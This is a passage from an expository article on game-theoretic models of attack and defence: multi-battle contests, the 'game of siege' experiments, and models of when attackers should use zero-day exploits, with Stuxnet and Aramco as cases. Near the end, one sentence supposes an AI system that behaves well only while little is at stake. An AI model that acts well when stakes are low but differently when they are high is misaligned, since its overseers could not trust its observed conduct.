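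Hausken also concluded that a sufficiently strong defender could make a series system completely secure. Where his formulas gave the attacker a negative payoff, he assumed that the attacker would stay out and the defender could keep the whole prize with almost no effort. Kovenock and Roberson pointed out in their comment that this cannot be an equilibrium, since a small attack would defeat a defence that weak. They listed about twenty later papers, some on sequential attacks, that relied on Hausken's solution to assume that both sides spread their effort evenly. It is safer to trust such results only where someone has checked that neither side would do better by staying out.

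### An experiment with four targets

The Purdue experiment by Kovenock and colleagues used four targets. The defender's prize was always 200 tokens, while the attacker's was 40 in half the rounds and 80 in the other half. Each student played 40 rounds under either the lottery or the auction form, half as attacker and half as defender, with a new random opponent each time. The instructions used the words "participants" and "boxes" instead of "attackers" and "targets". After each round, both players saw what the other had spent and who had won each target.

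| Form and attacker's prize | Attacked none | Attacked one | Attacked two or three | Attacked all four | Attacker's predicted success | Attacker's actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24% | 52% | 51% |
| Lottery, 80 | 5% | 46% | 17% | 32% | 74% | 68% |
| Auction, 40 | 28% | 61% | 5% | 6% | 40% | 33% |
| Auction, 80 | 11% | 70% | 7% | 12% | 69% | 68% |

Under the auction form, the students attacked at most one target, as theory predicts, in 89% of rounds with the smaller prize and 81% with the larger one. Under the lottery form, they attacked exactly one target about 45% of the time, although theory predicts attacks on all four.

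This mistake cost them little. Against a defender who follows the equilibrium in the 40-token rounds, the best attack on a single target earns 5.4 tokens on average and the best attack on all four earns 7.8, a difference worth about ten cents at the experiment's exchange rate. The gap was also small in the students' actual play, where attacks on all four targets earned 3.1 tokens on average in the 40-token rounds and attacks on one earned 2.8. In the 80-token rounds, attacks on one did slightly better. The gap in favour of attacking all four was wider when the researchers excluded attackers who had spent more than twice the predicted amount. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that real attackers would pass up a large gain from spreading their effort.

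Defenders gave up about as often as the theory predicts. In the lottery rounds with the larger attacker's prize, they left all four targets undefended 12% of the time, compared with a predicted 17%. But they spent too much, averaging 19.3 tokens per target instead of 13.1. They lost 14 tokens a round, which was worse than if they had never defended at all.

Kovenock and colleagues suggest their results could help explain why periods of intense terrorism are rare. A group that needs only one success may leave most targets alone even when it has the resources to attack more of them. The usual explanation is instead that terrorist groups lack the resources to attack everywhere.

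### What simultaneous models leave out

In all of these models, both sides commit their efforts before they see any results. Arce and colleagues defend this assumption for borders and computer networks, where defenders can hide their forces or move them at random, so attackers must act without knowing where they are. The assumption fits battles on successive nights less well, because both sides usually know whether last night's attack succeeded, even if the defender's forces stay hidden.

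Both sides save effort if they know the result of each battle before the next, because they can stop fighting once a breach ends the contest. If the defender has a 5/6 chance of winning each battle, a series of up to four battles lasts 3.1 battles on average. With the same effort per battle, each side therefore uses 22% less effort on average than it would on four simultaneous fronts.

The stakes also change during the series. Before the first of these four battles, the defender has a 48% chance of winning them all, but after three wins the chance is 83%. By then the defender has more to lose and the attacker has only one chance left, so both have reason to reconsider the effort they chose at the start. Winning the first battle only lets the defender fight the next one, so it justifies less effort. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, finds a discouragement effect of this kind in races,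 tugs-of-war and elimination contests, which he uses to explain why rivals often spend much less in total than the prize is worth.

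## Successive assaults on one target

A besieging army can storm the same wall night after night, and the garrison has to repel it every time. Each morning both sides know whether the wall held and can choose the next night's effort accordingly. Deck and Sheremeta (2012) modeled this kind of conflict in *Fight or Flight?* and called it the game of siege.

The attacker and the defender fight up to n successive battles. In each battle they choose their efforts simultaneously, and the larger effort wins, as in the auction form. Neither side recovers its effort, even if it wins. The game ends the first time the attacker wins a battle, and the attacker then receives a prize worth v_A. If the defender wins all n battles, it receives a prize worth v_D, which is larger than v_A. There are no other prizes, so a defender who wins nine battles and loses the tenth receives nothing for its effort.

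### The last battle

Suppose the prize is worth 150 to the defender and 50 to the attacker, and one battle is left. No fixed pair of efforts can be an equilibrium. If the attacker knew the defender would spend 20, it would spend 21, and the defender would then prefer 22. Each would keep outspending the other until the attacker did better by spending nothing. The defender would then need hardly any effort, so a small attack would succeed again.

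Both sides therefore choose their spending at random in equilibrium. The defender picks any amount from 0 to 50 with equal likelihood. The attacker spends nothing two-thirds of the time and otherwise picks an amount from the same range.

Neither side can do better than this. An attacker who spends any amount x up to 50 wins with chance x/50. Its average winnings are therefore x, so its expected net gain is zero. A defender who spends x in the same range wins with chance 2/3 + x/150. Multiplying that chance by the prize of 150 and subtracting x gives an expected net gain of 100, whatever x is.

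The same reasoning works for any two values. If winning the battle is worth V to the stronger side and v to the weaker side, the stronger side wins with probability 1 − v/(2V) and has an expected payoff of V − v, while the weaker side has an expected payoff of zero. If winning is worth 150 to the defender and 50 to the attacker, the defender wins 83% of the time and has an expected payoff of 100.

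### Working backwards

A longer siege can be solved by backward induction, which starts with the last battle and works back. With two battles left, a defender who wins the first earns the right to fight the last, which has a continuation value of 100, rather than the full 150. The attacker still fights for 50, because a win brings 50 and a loss leaves it with a last battle from which it expects nothing. The formulas now give the defender a 75% chance of winning the first battle and an expected payoff of 100 − 50 = 50.

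With three battles left, the defender fights for that 50, and the attacker also fights for 50. The battle is even, and the defender's expected payoff from it is zero.

| Battle | What holding is worth to the defender | What winning is worth to the attacker | Defender's average effort | Attacker's average effort | Chance that the defence holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
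| 2 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 25 | 8.3 | 83% |

The defender holds all three battles with chance 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.83, or 31%.

Each further battle reduces the defender's continuation value by the attacker's full valuation, v_A, because the attacker is willing to spend up to that much in any battle and the defender must be ready to match it every time. With k battles still to come after the present one, holding is worth v_D − k × v_A to the defender.

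The hazard in this siege falls from 50% to 25% to 17% because the defender has more to lose as the end comes nearer, which discourages the attacker. Neither side learns anything or grows weaker. The defender varies its effort at random, but its average effort stays the same throughout because it only has to make attacking a break-even choice, and the attacker's prize never changes.

Knowing the result of each battle saves the defender effort, but it doesn't make the defence safer. Under the auction form, with prizes of 200 for the defender (v_D) and 40 for the attacker (v_A), the defender holds four simultaneous fronts 60% of the time and survives a siege of four battles 49% of the time. Its expected payoff is 40 in both games because it spends less in the siege. Deck and Sheremeta note that the two payoffs are always equal when v_D is at least n × v_A.

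### When the defender concedes

If the siege with prizes of 150 and 50 has four battles instead of three, a defender who wins the first battle goes on to the three-battle siege, which is worth nothing to the defender. Any effort in the first battle would be wasted, so the defender makes none, and the attacker wins with the smallest possible attack.

In general, the defender concedes at once if there are at least v_D/v_A + 1 battles and fights if there are fewer.

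There can be an intermediate case just below the threshold. Suppose the defender's prize is 125 and there are three battles. Holding the first battle is worth 25 to the defender, while winning it is worth 50 to the attacker, so this time the attacker is the stronger side. The defender spends nothing on that battle half the time and wins it one time in four. If it survives, it is the stronger side in the remaining battles. Its chance of holding all three is 13%.

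If a siege has no last battle, the defender also surrenders immediately, but for a different reason. Winning a battle leaves the defender in the same position as before, minus the effort spent. The defender never receives a prize that makes up for that effort, so fighting can only leave them worse off, while conceding loses them nothing.

### The discouragement effect

Immediate surrender is an extreme case of the discouragement effect, in which the resources needed for future battles make the present one less worth winning. In the example, the two sides together spend about 81 on average when the siege has three battles, but almost nothing when it has four.

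The effect also arises in contests where both sides have the same goal. Suppose two equally good tennis players compete for a prize of 1 in a best-of-three match, and the larger effort always wins a set. If they reach one set all, they fight so hard in the deciding set that each expects to gain nothing from it. A player who loses the first set can at best reach that decider, and so gives up. Konrad shows that the effect is weaker under the lottery form, where each player expects to gain a quarter of the prize from a deciding set. In the second set, the player who is behind is then competing for that quarter and the leader for the other three quarters, so the player who is behind wins the set one time in four.

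Luck affects a siege similarly. The next table shows the chance that the defender wins every battle under each form, with prizes of 150 and 50.

| Battles | Auction form | Lottery form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 75% |
| 2 | 63% | 48% |
| 3 | 31% | 22% |
| 4 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1% |

Under the lottery form, the defender never gives up completely, because even a tiny effort always has some chance against a small attack, but by the fifth battle this makes little difference.

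In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the effect in a general model of two players competing for a common prize. They found that it persists in contests where the number of wins counts but their order does not, because an early lead always keeps its value. In such contests, total effort stays below the value of the prize by a fixed margin, however long the contest is. The effect fades if any lead can be reversed, for example if the contest may randomly reset after each battle. A siege has no such reversals, because the defender's past wins cannot be undone and a breach ends the contest.

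### An experiment with 96 students

Deck and Sheremeta tested the model on 96 undergraduates at Chapman University. Each student played 20 sieges, ten as attacker and ten as defender, with a new random opponent each time. The instructions referred only to "participants" and "rounds". After every battle, each player saw what the other had spent. The attacker's prize was always 50 francs, an experimental currency exchanged at 25 to the dollar.

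Each student played only one of three treatments. In the baseline, with three battles and a defender's prize of 150 francs, the defender should fight. Deck and Sheremeta lowered the prize to 100 francs in one of the other treatments and added a fourth battle in the other. Either change means the defender should concede at once.

| Battles | Defender's prize | Predicted chance of holding | Observed chance | Defender's payoff, predicted and actual | Attacker's payoff, predicted and actual |
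|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 31% | 41% | 0, −6.7 | 0, −6.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 29% | 0, −7.5 | 50, 11.6 |
| 4 | 150 | 0 | 27% | 0, −17.4 | 50, 3.2 |

As the model predicted, a smaller prize and an extra battle each made a successful defence less likely. But defenders rarely surrendered when the model predicted they would, spending nothing in fewer than 5% of those battles. In the first battle of the four-battle siege, they spent 18.4 francs on average and won 63% of the time.

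Both surrender treatments are exactly at the threshold, so a slightly larger prize would have given the defender some reason to fight. That doesn't explain much, because even with a prize of 110 francs instead of 100, a defender in equilibrium would spend nothing in the opening battle 80% of the time and would win it only 10% of the time. The students with a prize of 100 won that battle 55% of the time.

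The refusal to surrender cost the attackers more than it cost the defenders. In the four-battle siege, defenders lost 17.4 francs by fighting, when surrendering would have left them at zero. Attackers made 3.2 francs instead of the 50 they should have collected for almost no effort. A defender known never to concede might therefore persuade an attacker to stay away. The students could not build such a reputation, because their opponents were anonymous and changed after every siege.

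Discouragement was much weaker than the model predicts. Adding a fourth battle reduced total spending from about 103 francs to about 91, whereas the predicted drop was from 81 francs to almost zero.

Spending also did not follow the pattern it should have over the course of a siege. In the baseline, defenders should have spent an average of 25 francs in every battle, but they spent 26.8, then 32.6, then 39.2. Attackers should have spent less as the end approached, but they spent more in the two surrender treatments and showed no clear trend in the baseline.

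Deck and Sheremeta considered several explanations for the overspending:

- The students may have fallen for the sunk cost fallacy, throwing good money after bad. Defenders who had spent more in earlier battles did spend more in the last one. But attackers who had spent more spent less, so this is unlikely to be the main cause.
- Aversion to risk would have made defenders concede sooner, not later.
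- Inexperience should have worn off, and behaviour showed no clear trend over the 20 sieges.
- The students may have enjoyed winning battles, or wanted to spite their opponents. They may also have wanted something to do, having turned up for an experiment.

Some apparent overspending is consistent with the equilibrium. Students playing the attacker in the baseline spent more than their 50-franc prize in 15% of sieges, close to the 13% or so that the equilibrium strategies imply. An attacker who has already spent 40 francs cannot recover them but still has 50 to gain from the next battle, so it can be rational to keep spending. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) shows that in long contests a player can rationally spend several times the value of the prize for this reason.

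The most striking pattern in the attackers' behaviour also calls for caution, because equilibrium play would produce it about as often in the baseline. In nearly half of the sieges that reached a third battle, the largest attack was at least ten times the next largest. An attacker who follows the baseline equilibrium spends nothing in the second battle half the time and nothing in the third two-thirds of the time, so about half of the baseline sieges that reach a third battle should contain one dominant attack, and 47% did. Deck and Sheremeta compare the pattern to guerrilla warfare and connect it with the single-target attacks that other experimenters saw in games with simultaneous fronts. The timing departed more clearly from the model, which puts the heaviest attacks at the start.

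### A defender who is paid for every night

The surrender result depends heavily on when the defender gets its prize. In the game of siege, the defender gets nothing until the last battle is over. But a government that falls after a year has still governed for that year, and a company whose network is breached in June has still done business until then.

Suppose, then, that each battle held pays the defender b, on top of the prize at the end. Let W_k be the defender's expected payoff when k battles are left, and let U_k be the attacker's. A defender who holds the present battle gets b and moves on to a position worth W_(k−1). An attacker who wins gets v_A but gives up the U_(k−1) it could have expected from later battles. The two sides therefore fight for these stakes:

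- defender: b + W_(k−1)
- attacker: v_A − U_(k−1)

As in any all-pay auction, the side with the larger stake gains the difference and the other side gains nothing. This gives a recursion that starts from W_0 = v_D and U_0 = 0:

W_k = max(0, b + W_(k−1) − v_A + U_(k−1))

U_k = U_(k−1) + max(0, v_A − U_(k−1) − b − W_(k−1))

As long as the defender has the larger stake, each extra battle changes its payoff by b − v_A. Without the payment b, the defender loses v_A per extra battle, as found earlier. If b is greater than v_A, extra battles make the defender better off, and it never concedes.

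The table shows the defender's chance of holding the present battle, with final prizes of 150 and 50 as before.

| Battles left, with this one | No payment | 10 for each battle held | 60 for each battle held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 84% | 88% |
| 2 | 75% | 79% | 89% |
| 3 | 50% | 69% | 89% |
| 4 | 0 | 40% | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 13% | 90% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 90% |

Even a payment of 10 stops the defender from surrendering outright. With six or more battles left, the two sides fight evenly over small stakes. The defender fights for tonight's 10, since its later battles are worth nothing to it. The attacker can expect 40 from waiting, so it too gains only 10 by winning tonight. Konrad and Kovenock found something similar in a more general contest that pays a small prize to the winner of each battle. Every battle is then worth fighting, and once one side has a clear advantage in the overall contest,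 the two fight on even terms for the small prize alone.

Even with a payment of 10, the defender still wins all six battles of a siege only about 1% of the time. The payment leads a defender who would otherwise give up to fight one night at a time, expecting no profit.

With a payment of 60, which is more than the attacker's prize, the defender is in a much better position but will still probably lose a long siege. It survives ten battles 35% of the time and a hundred battles about 1% of the time. Defending is still well worthwhile, because the defender's expected payoff from the hundred-battle siege is 1,150.

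Konrad describes a harsher case, in which the attacker takes over whatever the defender was protecting. An owner receives 1 in each period from an asset and must defend it each time against a new rival, under the lottery form. If income next period counts for a fraction δ of income now, ownership at the start of a period is worth 1/(4 − δ). Even a very patient owner therefore values it at no more than a third of one period's income. With δ at 0.99, the asset would be worth 100 periods' income if nobody contested it, but future fights use up nearly all of that value. In a related model, Konrad found that a bandit who can come back tomorrow fights less hard today than one with a single chance. The attacker in the siege with small payments holds back for the same reason.

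A defender can also gain by delaying a loss. If the defender would lose 1,000 in a breach and discounts the future by 1% a period, each period of delay is worth about 10. *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War* (Klumpp, 2021) describes a model by Gelder in which a player who has fallen behind makes a "last stand" for this reason.

The recursion can also be used to check one possible explanation for the students' stubbornness, which is that they valued winning a battle as much as some extra amount of money. If attackers and defenders valued it equally, the predicted chance of holding four battles would never exceed 8%, however large the amount, whereas the students held 27% of the time. If only the defenders valued it, at 10 francs a battle, the predictions for the three treatments would be 46%, 15% and 18%. These are closer to the observed 41%, 29% and 27%, but still leave much of the stubbornness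 unexplained.

### Forces that run out

The surrender result also assumes that resources have a use outside the siege, because a defender who concedes does so to save them. Klumpp points out that this is often untrue in war, since mortar shells have no civilian use. In models of such cases, each side has a fixed budget and gains nothing by leaving any of it unspent.

When the winner is the first side to reach a given number of victories, both sides divide their remaining forces evenly among the remaining battles, and the odds in each battle stay the same. Under the lottery form, dividing forces evenly is also an equilibrium in a siege. A defender with three times the attacker's total force then wins each battle 75% of the time. The defender never surrenders, but a longer siege still favours the attacker, because the defender wins all three battles 42% of the time and all ten only 6% of the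 time.

Levitin and Hausken (2010), in *Resource Distribution in Multiple Attacks Against a Single Target*, also gave both sides limited resources. The attacker sees the result of each attack and can stop once it has destroyed the target. They asked whether the attacker should put all its resources into one large attack or spread them over several, and whether successive attacks should grow, shrink or stay the same size. They used the lottery form instead of Deck and Sheremeta's auction form. Deck and Sheremeta could solve their game exactly, but this model was too complex for many exact results, so Levitin and Hausken relied mostly on numerical simulation.

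The benefit of splitting an attack into successive assaults can depend on contest intensity, the decisiveness r of the contest success function. Suppose a wall would stop one full-strength assault nine times in ten, and the attacker splits its force into ten equal assaults on successive nights. If the wall stays equally strong throughout, the odds are the same as when the attacker divides its force among ten fronts. Splitting raises the chance of a breach from 10% to 29% when r is 0.5, but barely changes it when r is 1 and greatly reduces it when r is 2. Against such a wall, splitting is therefore worthwhile only when luck matters a great deal. But if the defender must also divide its resources among the ten nights, the ratio of efforts each night is the same as in the single assault, and the attacker does as well as one who returns at full strength every night, whatever r is. The attacker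 gains most from repeated assaults when they wear the defence down.

An attacker may also misjudge whether an attack destroyed the target. Levitin and Hausken (2012), in *Resource Distribution in Multiple Attacks with Imperfect Detection of the Attack Outcome*, extended their model to include this error. Mistaking a destroyed target for an intact one wastes further attacks, while the opposite mistake ends the campaign too early.

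### Why long sieges are rare

Deck and Sheremeta asked why attacks are not common if long contests favour attackers as much as the game of siege implies. They suggested that the model leaves out several things that hold real attackers back. The attacker in the model never runs short of resources and has only one possible target. It also spends only on effort that improves its chance of winning, whereas real attackers face other deterrents, such as the risk of capture.

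They also suggested that a breach may be worth far less to the attacker than a successful defence is to the defender. When the attacker's prize, v_A, is very small compared with the defender's, v_D, both sides spend little, and the defender can face many battles before it concedes. If the defender's prize is a thousand times the attacker's, the defender's equilibrium chance of holding is 95% for 100 battles, 71% for 500 and 2% for 1,000. With 1,001 battles, the defender gives up at the start.

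An attacker therefore wants a siege to last as long as possible, and Deck and Sheremeta note that besieging armies have often tried to prolong them. But food runs out and the weather worsens. A garrison that knows the besiegers must leave before winter can count the battles it still has to win, and may decide they are few enough to be worth fighting.

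## Attackers who choose when to strike

Besiegers who must leave before winter have to attack while they can. Other attackers have more time and may do better to leave a weak point alone for years. A spy who has found a way into an enemy ministry can use it today, but doing so may expose it, and it could be far more useful in a war next year.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied this choice for double agents, broken codes and new weapons. Each can produce a surprise but may stop working once the other side has seen it used. A disputed example is the German air raid on Coventry in 1940. The writer Anthony Cave Brown claimed that Britain chose not to act on a warning from decoded German messages, so that Germany would not realise Britain was reading them. Axelrod notes that other historians deny this.

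He illustrated the problem with a dice game in which a player can collect after any roll or pay to roll again. The average winnings he lists fit a game that pays $3 a point and charges $3.50 a roll. A player who accepts the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises that to $8.25. A player who insists on a six loses an average of $3, because the rolls cost more than the six pays.

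### Stealth and persistence

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev adapted the model to attacks on computer systems. Such attacks often use zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The maker might find and fix the flaw at any time, so waiting to attack carries a risk too.

The stealth of a means of attack, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it unused. Both depend on the target as well as the attacker, since a vigilant target notices intrusions sooner and installs patches faster.

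The stakes, s, are what the attacker would gain by striking this year. The attacker knows the current stakes and how often each level of stakes occurs, but not when the next crisis will come. The attacker sets a threshold, T, and strikes whenever the stakes are at least that high. G(T) is the average gain from a strike under that policy. The value today of a dollar received next year is w, which Axelrod and Iliev call the discount rate and set at 0.9.

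Let V be the total value of the means of attack to its owner. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker gains G(T) on average and keeps something worth wSV. In any other year it gains nothing and keeps something worth wPV. Therefore

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w (P − S)]

Suppose a roll of a die sets the stakes each year, with P = 0.8, S = 0.4 and w = 0.9. An attacker who strikes only when the roll is at least 3 does so in two years out of three and gains 4.5 per strike on average. The numerator is then 3 and the denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so V is 5.77.

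| Threshold | Chance of striking in a given year | Average gain from a strike | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6 | 2.94 |

The best policy is to wait for a 3, though waiting for a 2 is almost as good. In a single year, striking brings s + wSV and waiting brings wPV, so striking is worthwhile only if s is at least w(P − S)V. This threshold is the expected loss from using the means of attack, which is the extra chance of losing it multiplied by what it would be worth next year. Here the threshold is 0.36 × 5.77, or 2.08, so a roll of 2 is just too low.

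### What makes an attacker patient

Call the break-even level c. In any year the attacker can at least wait, which is worth wPV, and it gains a further s − c if the stakes are above c. V is therefore the average of that extra gain (counting zero in years when s is below c) divided by 1 − wP. Substituting this into c = w(P − S)V gives

c = [w(P − S) / (1 − wP)] × average of max(s − c, 0)

The average on the right falls as c rises, so a larger ratio in the brackets means a higher break-even level for any distribution of stakes. The ratio rises with persistence and falls with stealth. It also rises with w, because an attacker who cares more about the future has more reason to wait.

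An attacker benefits from more persistence and more stealth, but greater persistence favors waiting, while greater stealth favors striking sooner. In the die game, with stealth always half of persistence, the best threshold is 1 when persistence is 40% or less, 3 when it is 80% and 4 when it is 100%. With persistence fixed at 80%, raising stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1 and nearly triples the value of the means of attack, from 4.29 to 12.50.

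Attackers also have more reason to wait when stakes are occasionally very large. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold is 8, so the attacker strikes in half of all years instead of two-thirds. Now suppose the stakes are 1 in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. Saving the means of attack for the high-stakes year is worth 35, while using it every year is worth only 17. It is therefore rational to save every such means of attack, even though only about 5% would ever be used. With persistence at 80%, the flaw will probably disappear long before the high-stakes year.

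An attacker has no reason to wait if the stakes never change. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who steal credit card details, and suggest that the same may be true of terrorists bent on causing harm. Similarly, Axelrod observed that treaty negotiators can sometimes design a staged withdrawal or disarmament so that every stage has similar stakes, which leaves no especially good moment for a surprise violation.

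### Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco

Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It infected the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. The worm sped up some centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, and it kept the control panel from showing the change. It went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high, because delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran was able to build a bomb. Axelrod and Iliev judge that the worm had good stealth but poor persistence, since it relied on four zero-day exploits. Under these conditions, the best choice in their model is to use the worm as soon as possible, which is apparently what happened.

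The judgement about persistence is open to question. Fixing any one flaw can disable an attack that needs four. But Axelrod and Iliev also report that over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two web browsers. If each of Stuxnet's four flaws had a 5% chance of rediscovery in three years, there would be an 81% chance that none of them was rediscovered in that time, which suggests that the worm's persistence was high.

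The second case is the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which American officials attributed to Iran. The malware spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the company's critical systems, which were on separate networks. Aramco noticed the attack promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Errors in the malware suggest its programmers were in a hurry.

Such poor stealth is a reason to wait for high stakes. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the stakes must have been high, presumably because Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it would not be passive after Stuxnet. They may be right, but their main evidence for high stakes is that Iran attacked. If Iran had waited, they could have used the same model to explain the delay by low stakes.

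In 2010, China cut off exports of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in production elsewhere, so the threat would not work as well again. Axelrod and Iliev criticise this one decision because they think China should have saved the threat for something more important. They therefore treat an early strike as support for the model when the stakes look high, but as the attacker's mistake when the stakes look low.

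### A rival model of the same attacks

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that "stakes" is too vague to measure, and that in a polarised political climate every situation seems to be high-stakes. They also want to count the losses that follow discovery, such as the damage to relations between the United States and Germany after reports that American spies had tapped Angela Merkel's phone. In their model, the attacker chooses a launch date, τ. The weapon brings a gain G(t) in each period while it stays hidden, and a loss L, which is a negative number, in each period after the target discovers it:

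V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t × (G(t) S^(t−τ) + L (1 − S^(t−τ)))

The sum runs over all periods after the launch, and expected values replace any gains that are still uncertain.

If gains and losses are constant, the attacker should launch immediately or never. For Stuxnet, Paulson and Griffin choose a gain of 5, a loss of 2, persistence of 0.2, stealth of 0.8 and w = 0.9. The discounted gains from an immediate launch then total 17.9 and the losses total 12.9, so the attacker should launch.

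The formula is flawed because it applies persistence only to the gain in the launch period, so a weapon that stopped working before its launch would still bring gains and losses in later periods. P^τ should multiply the whole expression. The now-or-never rule still holds with this correction, because each period of delay multiplies the weapon's total value by Pw, which shrinks any profit or loss.

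Paulson and Griffin also simulated gains that move up or down at random by a fixed step each period. Over 10,000 runs, the best launch date was usually the last one available when the step was 5, and around the first period when it was 50. But they picked the best date in each run after seeing how the gains turned out, which an attacker cannot do.

Both models fit Stuxnet and Aramco, but for different reasons. Paulson and Griffin infer from the speed of the Aramco attack that Iran either expected very large gains or thought future gains were very uncertain. Yet in their Stuxnet example, greater uncertainty makes an immediate launch less likely to be the best choice. Their Stuxnet figures also imply that the worm was four times as likely to survive if used as if left unused. Researchers can fit either model to the same four events by choosing values for unmeasured quantities afterwards, so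 the events are little help in deciding between the models. To test them properly, researchers would need to estimate stealth and persistence first and then check whether attackers use short-lived exploits sooner.

Axelrod and Iliev made one of their predictions before there was evidence to test it. They expected a growing market in zero-day exploits to lower the price of each one by increasing supply and making rediscovery more likely. At the time, the most valuable exploits reportedly sold for more than $100,000. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that by 2024 the broker Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for ways into an iPhone. People in the industry attribute the rise to better-protected devices, which take more time to break into. The model's reasoning may still hold with all else equal, but it did not predict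 the rise in prices.

### When tension comes before war

Paulson and Griffin also point out that future stakes usually depend on current ones. In the die game, a high roll this year doesn't make a high roll next year any more likely. But real crises build up, and a moderately tense year can be a sign that a much more important one is coming.

Axelrod had already noted that a threshold is the best rule in his own model but not always in a broader class that includes Markov processes, in which the chances for the next period depend on the present state. Suppose the stakes are 1 in a quiet year, 3 in a tense year and 20 in a war. A tense year leads to war half the time and to a quiet year otherwise. A quiet year has only a 2% chance of leading to a tense one. The attacker can strike once, and persistence and w are 0.8 and 0.9 as before.

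In a quiet year, striking brings 1 and waiting is worth only 0.81, so the attacker strikes. In a tense year, striking brings 3 but waiting is worth 7.56, because war may be next. The attacker therefore strikes when the stakes are 1 or 20 and waits when they are 3. Attacks stop as tension rises because the attacker is saving its weapon for a possible war, but a defender might think that deterrence is working.

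### Why quiet is weak evidence

The earlier calculations about clean records assumed that attempts came regardless of the stakes. If the attacker is waiting, a quiet period may contain no attempts.

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that a hostile state has working access to the defender's power grid, and then ten years pass without an attack. If a state with such access would have a 20% chance of attacking successfully each year, the ten quiet years reduce the defender's estimate to 10%. If it would attack only in a type of crisis that happens in 1% of years, and its access keeps working throughout, the estimate falls only to 47%. If the defender also knows that no such crisis occurred, the estimate should not change at all.

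The rule of three has the same weakness. After 120 months without a breach, it gives a 95% upper bound of 2.5% on the monthly chance of a breach. But if the attacker would have struck only during two crises in that time, the record contains only two trials, and the 95% upper bound on the chance of a breach in the next crisis is 78%.

A defender who repels everyday attacks learns mostly about the tools that attackers are willing to lose. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. An AI system that behaves well when little is at stake would present the same difficulty. Axelrod thought that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large.

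Averages also understate the damage that a patient attacker does, because the attacker strikes in the years when the defender has most to lose. With the die whose stakes run from 1 to 32, the attacker strikes in half of all years, and the stakes average 10.5 across all years. If the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, the expected loss is 9.3 a year while the means of attack lasts. Multiplying the strike rate by the average stakes gives only about 5.3.

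### Forcing the attacker to strike early

A defender can make waiting less attractive by shortening persistence, for example by patching faster or replacing systems sooner than an attacker expects. In the original die game, suppose the defender cuts persistence from 80% to 40%, and stealth falls with it from 40% to 20%. The attacker's best threshold drops from 3 to 1, and the value of its means of attack falls from 5.77 to 4.27. But the expected loss in the first year rises from 3 to 3.5, because the attacker no longer holds back when the stakes are low.

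Counterterrorism can have the same short-term drawback. Jensen's *The Timing of Terrorist Attacks* models small groups that can strike now or keep preparing for a bigger attack. More police work makes further preparation riskier, so existing groups attack sooner and the number of attempts can rise for a while. His *Fighting terrorism may actually increase the risk of terrorist attacks* (Good Authority, 2016) applies this to the Brussels bombings of March 2016, which came days after police raided the group's safe houses. According to media reports, the attackers struck earlier than planned, and the explosives they left behind suggest they had intended a larger attack. Jensen also wonders whether haste explains why the bombs failed to explode in London on 21 July 2005, two weeks after the attacks that killed 52 people there.

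A rival can shorten persistence as well. *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012) models two countries searching for the same software flaw. A country that finds it can spend time building a better weapon, but once both know of the flaw, they attack immediately. If its weapon improves steadily, the first country to find the flaw should wait another period only while the expected improvement exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that its rival finds the flaw multiplied by the damage the rival would then do. Suppose the weapon's value grows by 1 each period until it reaches 5, and the rival has a 20% chance per period of finding the flaw and doing damage of 1. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 per period, so the country should wait until the weapon is worth 5. If the rival could do damage of more than 5, the country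 should attack immediately.

AI may now be reducing the persistence of exploits across the software industry. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 for a single release. By comparison, Finifter and colleagues, cited by Axelrod and Iliev, counted over 400 serious flaws found in Firefox in the three years from 2009 to 2012. Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects AI to expose exploits that governments have kept for years. Whether any particular exploit is at risk depends on how many flaws remain undiscovered and how quickly maintainers can check the reports and ship fixes.

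An online post from 2026, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, raises the possibility that owners of such exploits will rush to use them first. It also gives reasons for doubt:

- Mythos may not find the same flaws that people have been saving. In that case their persistence has hardly changed.
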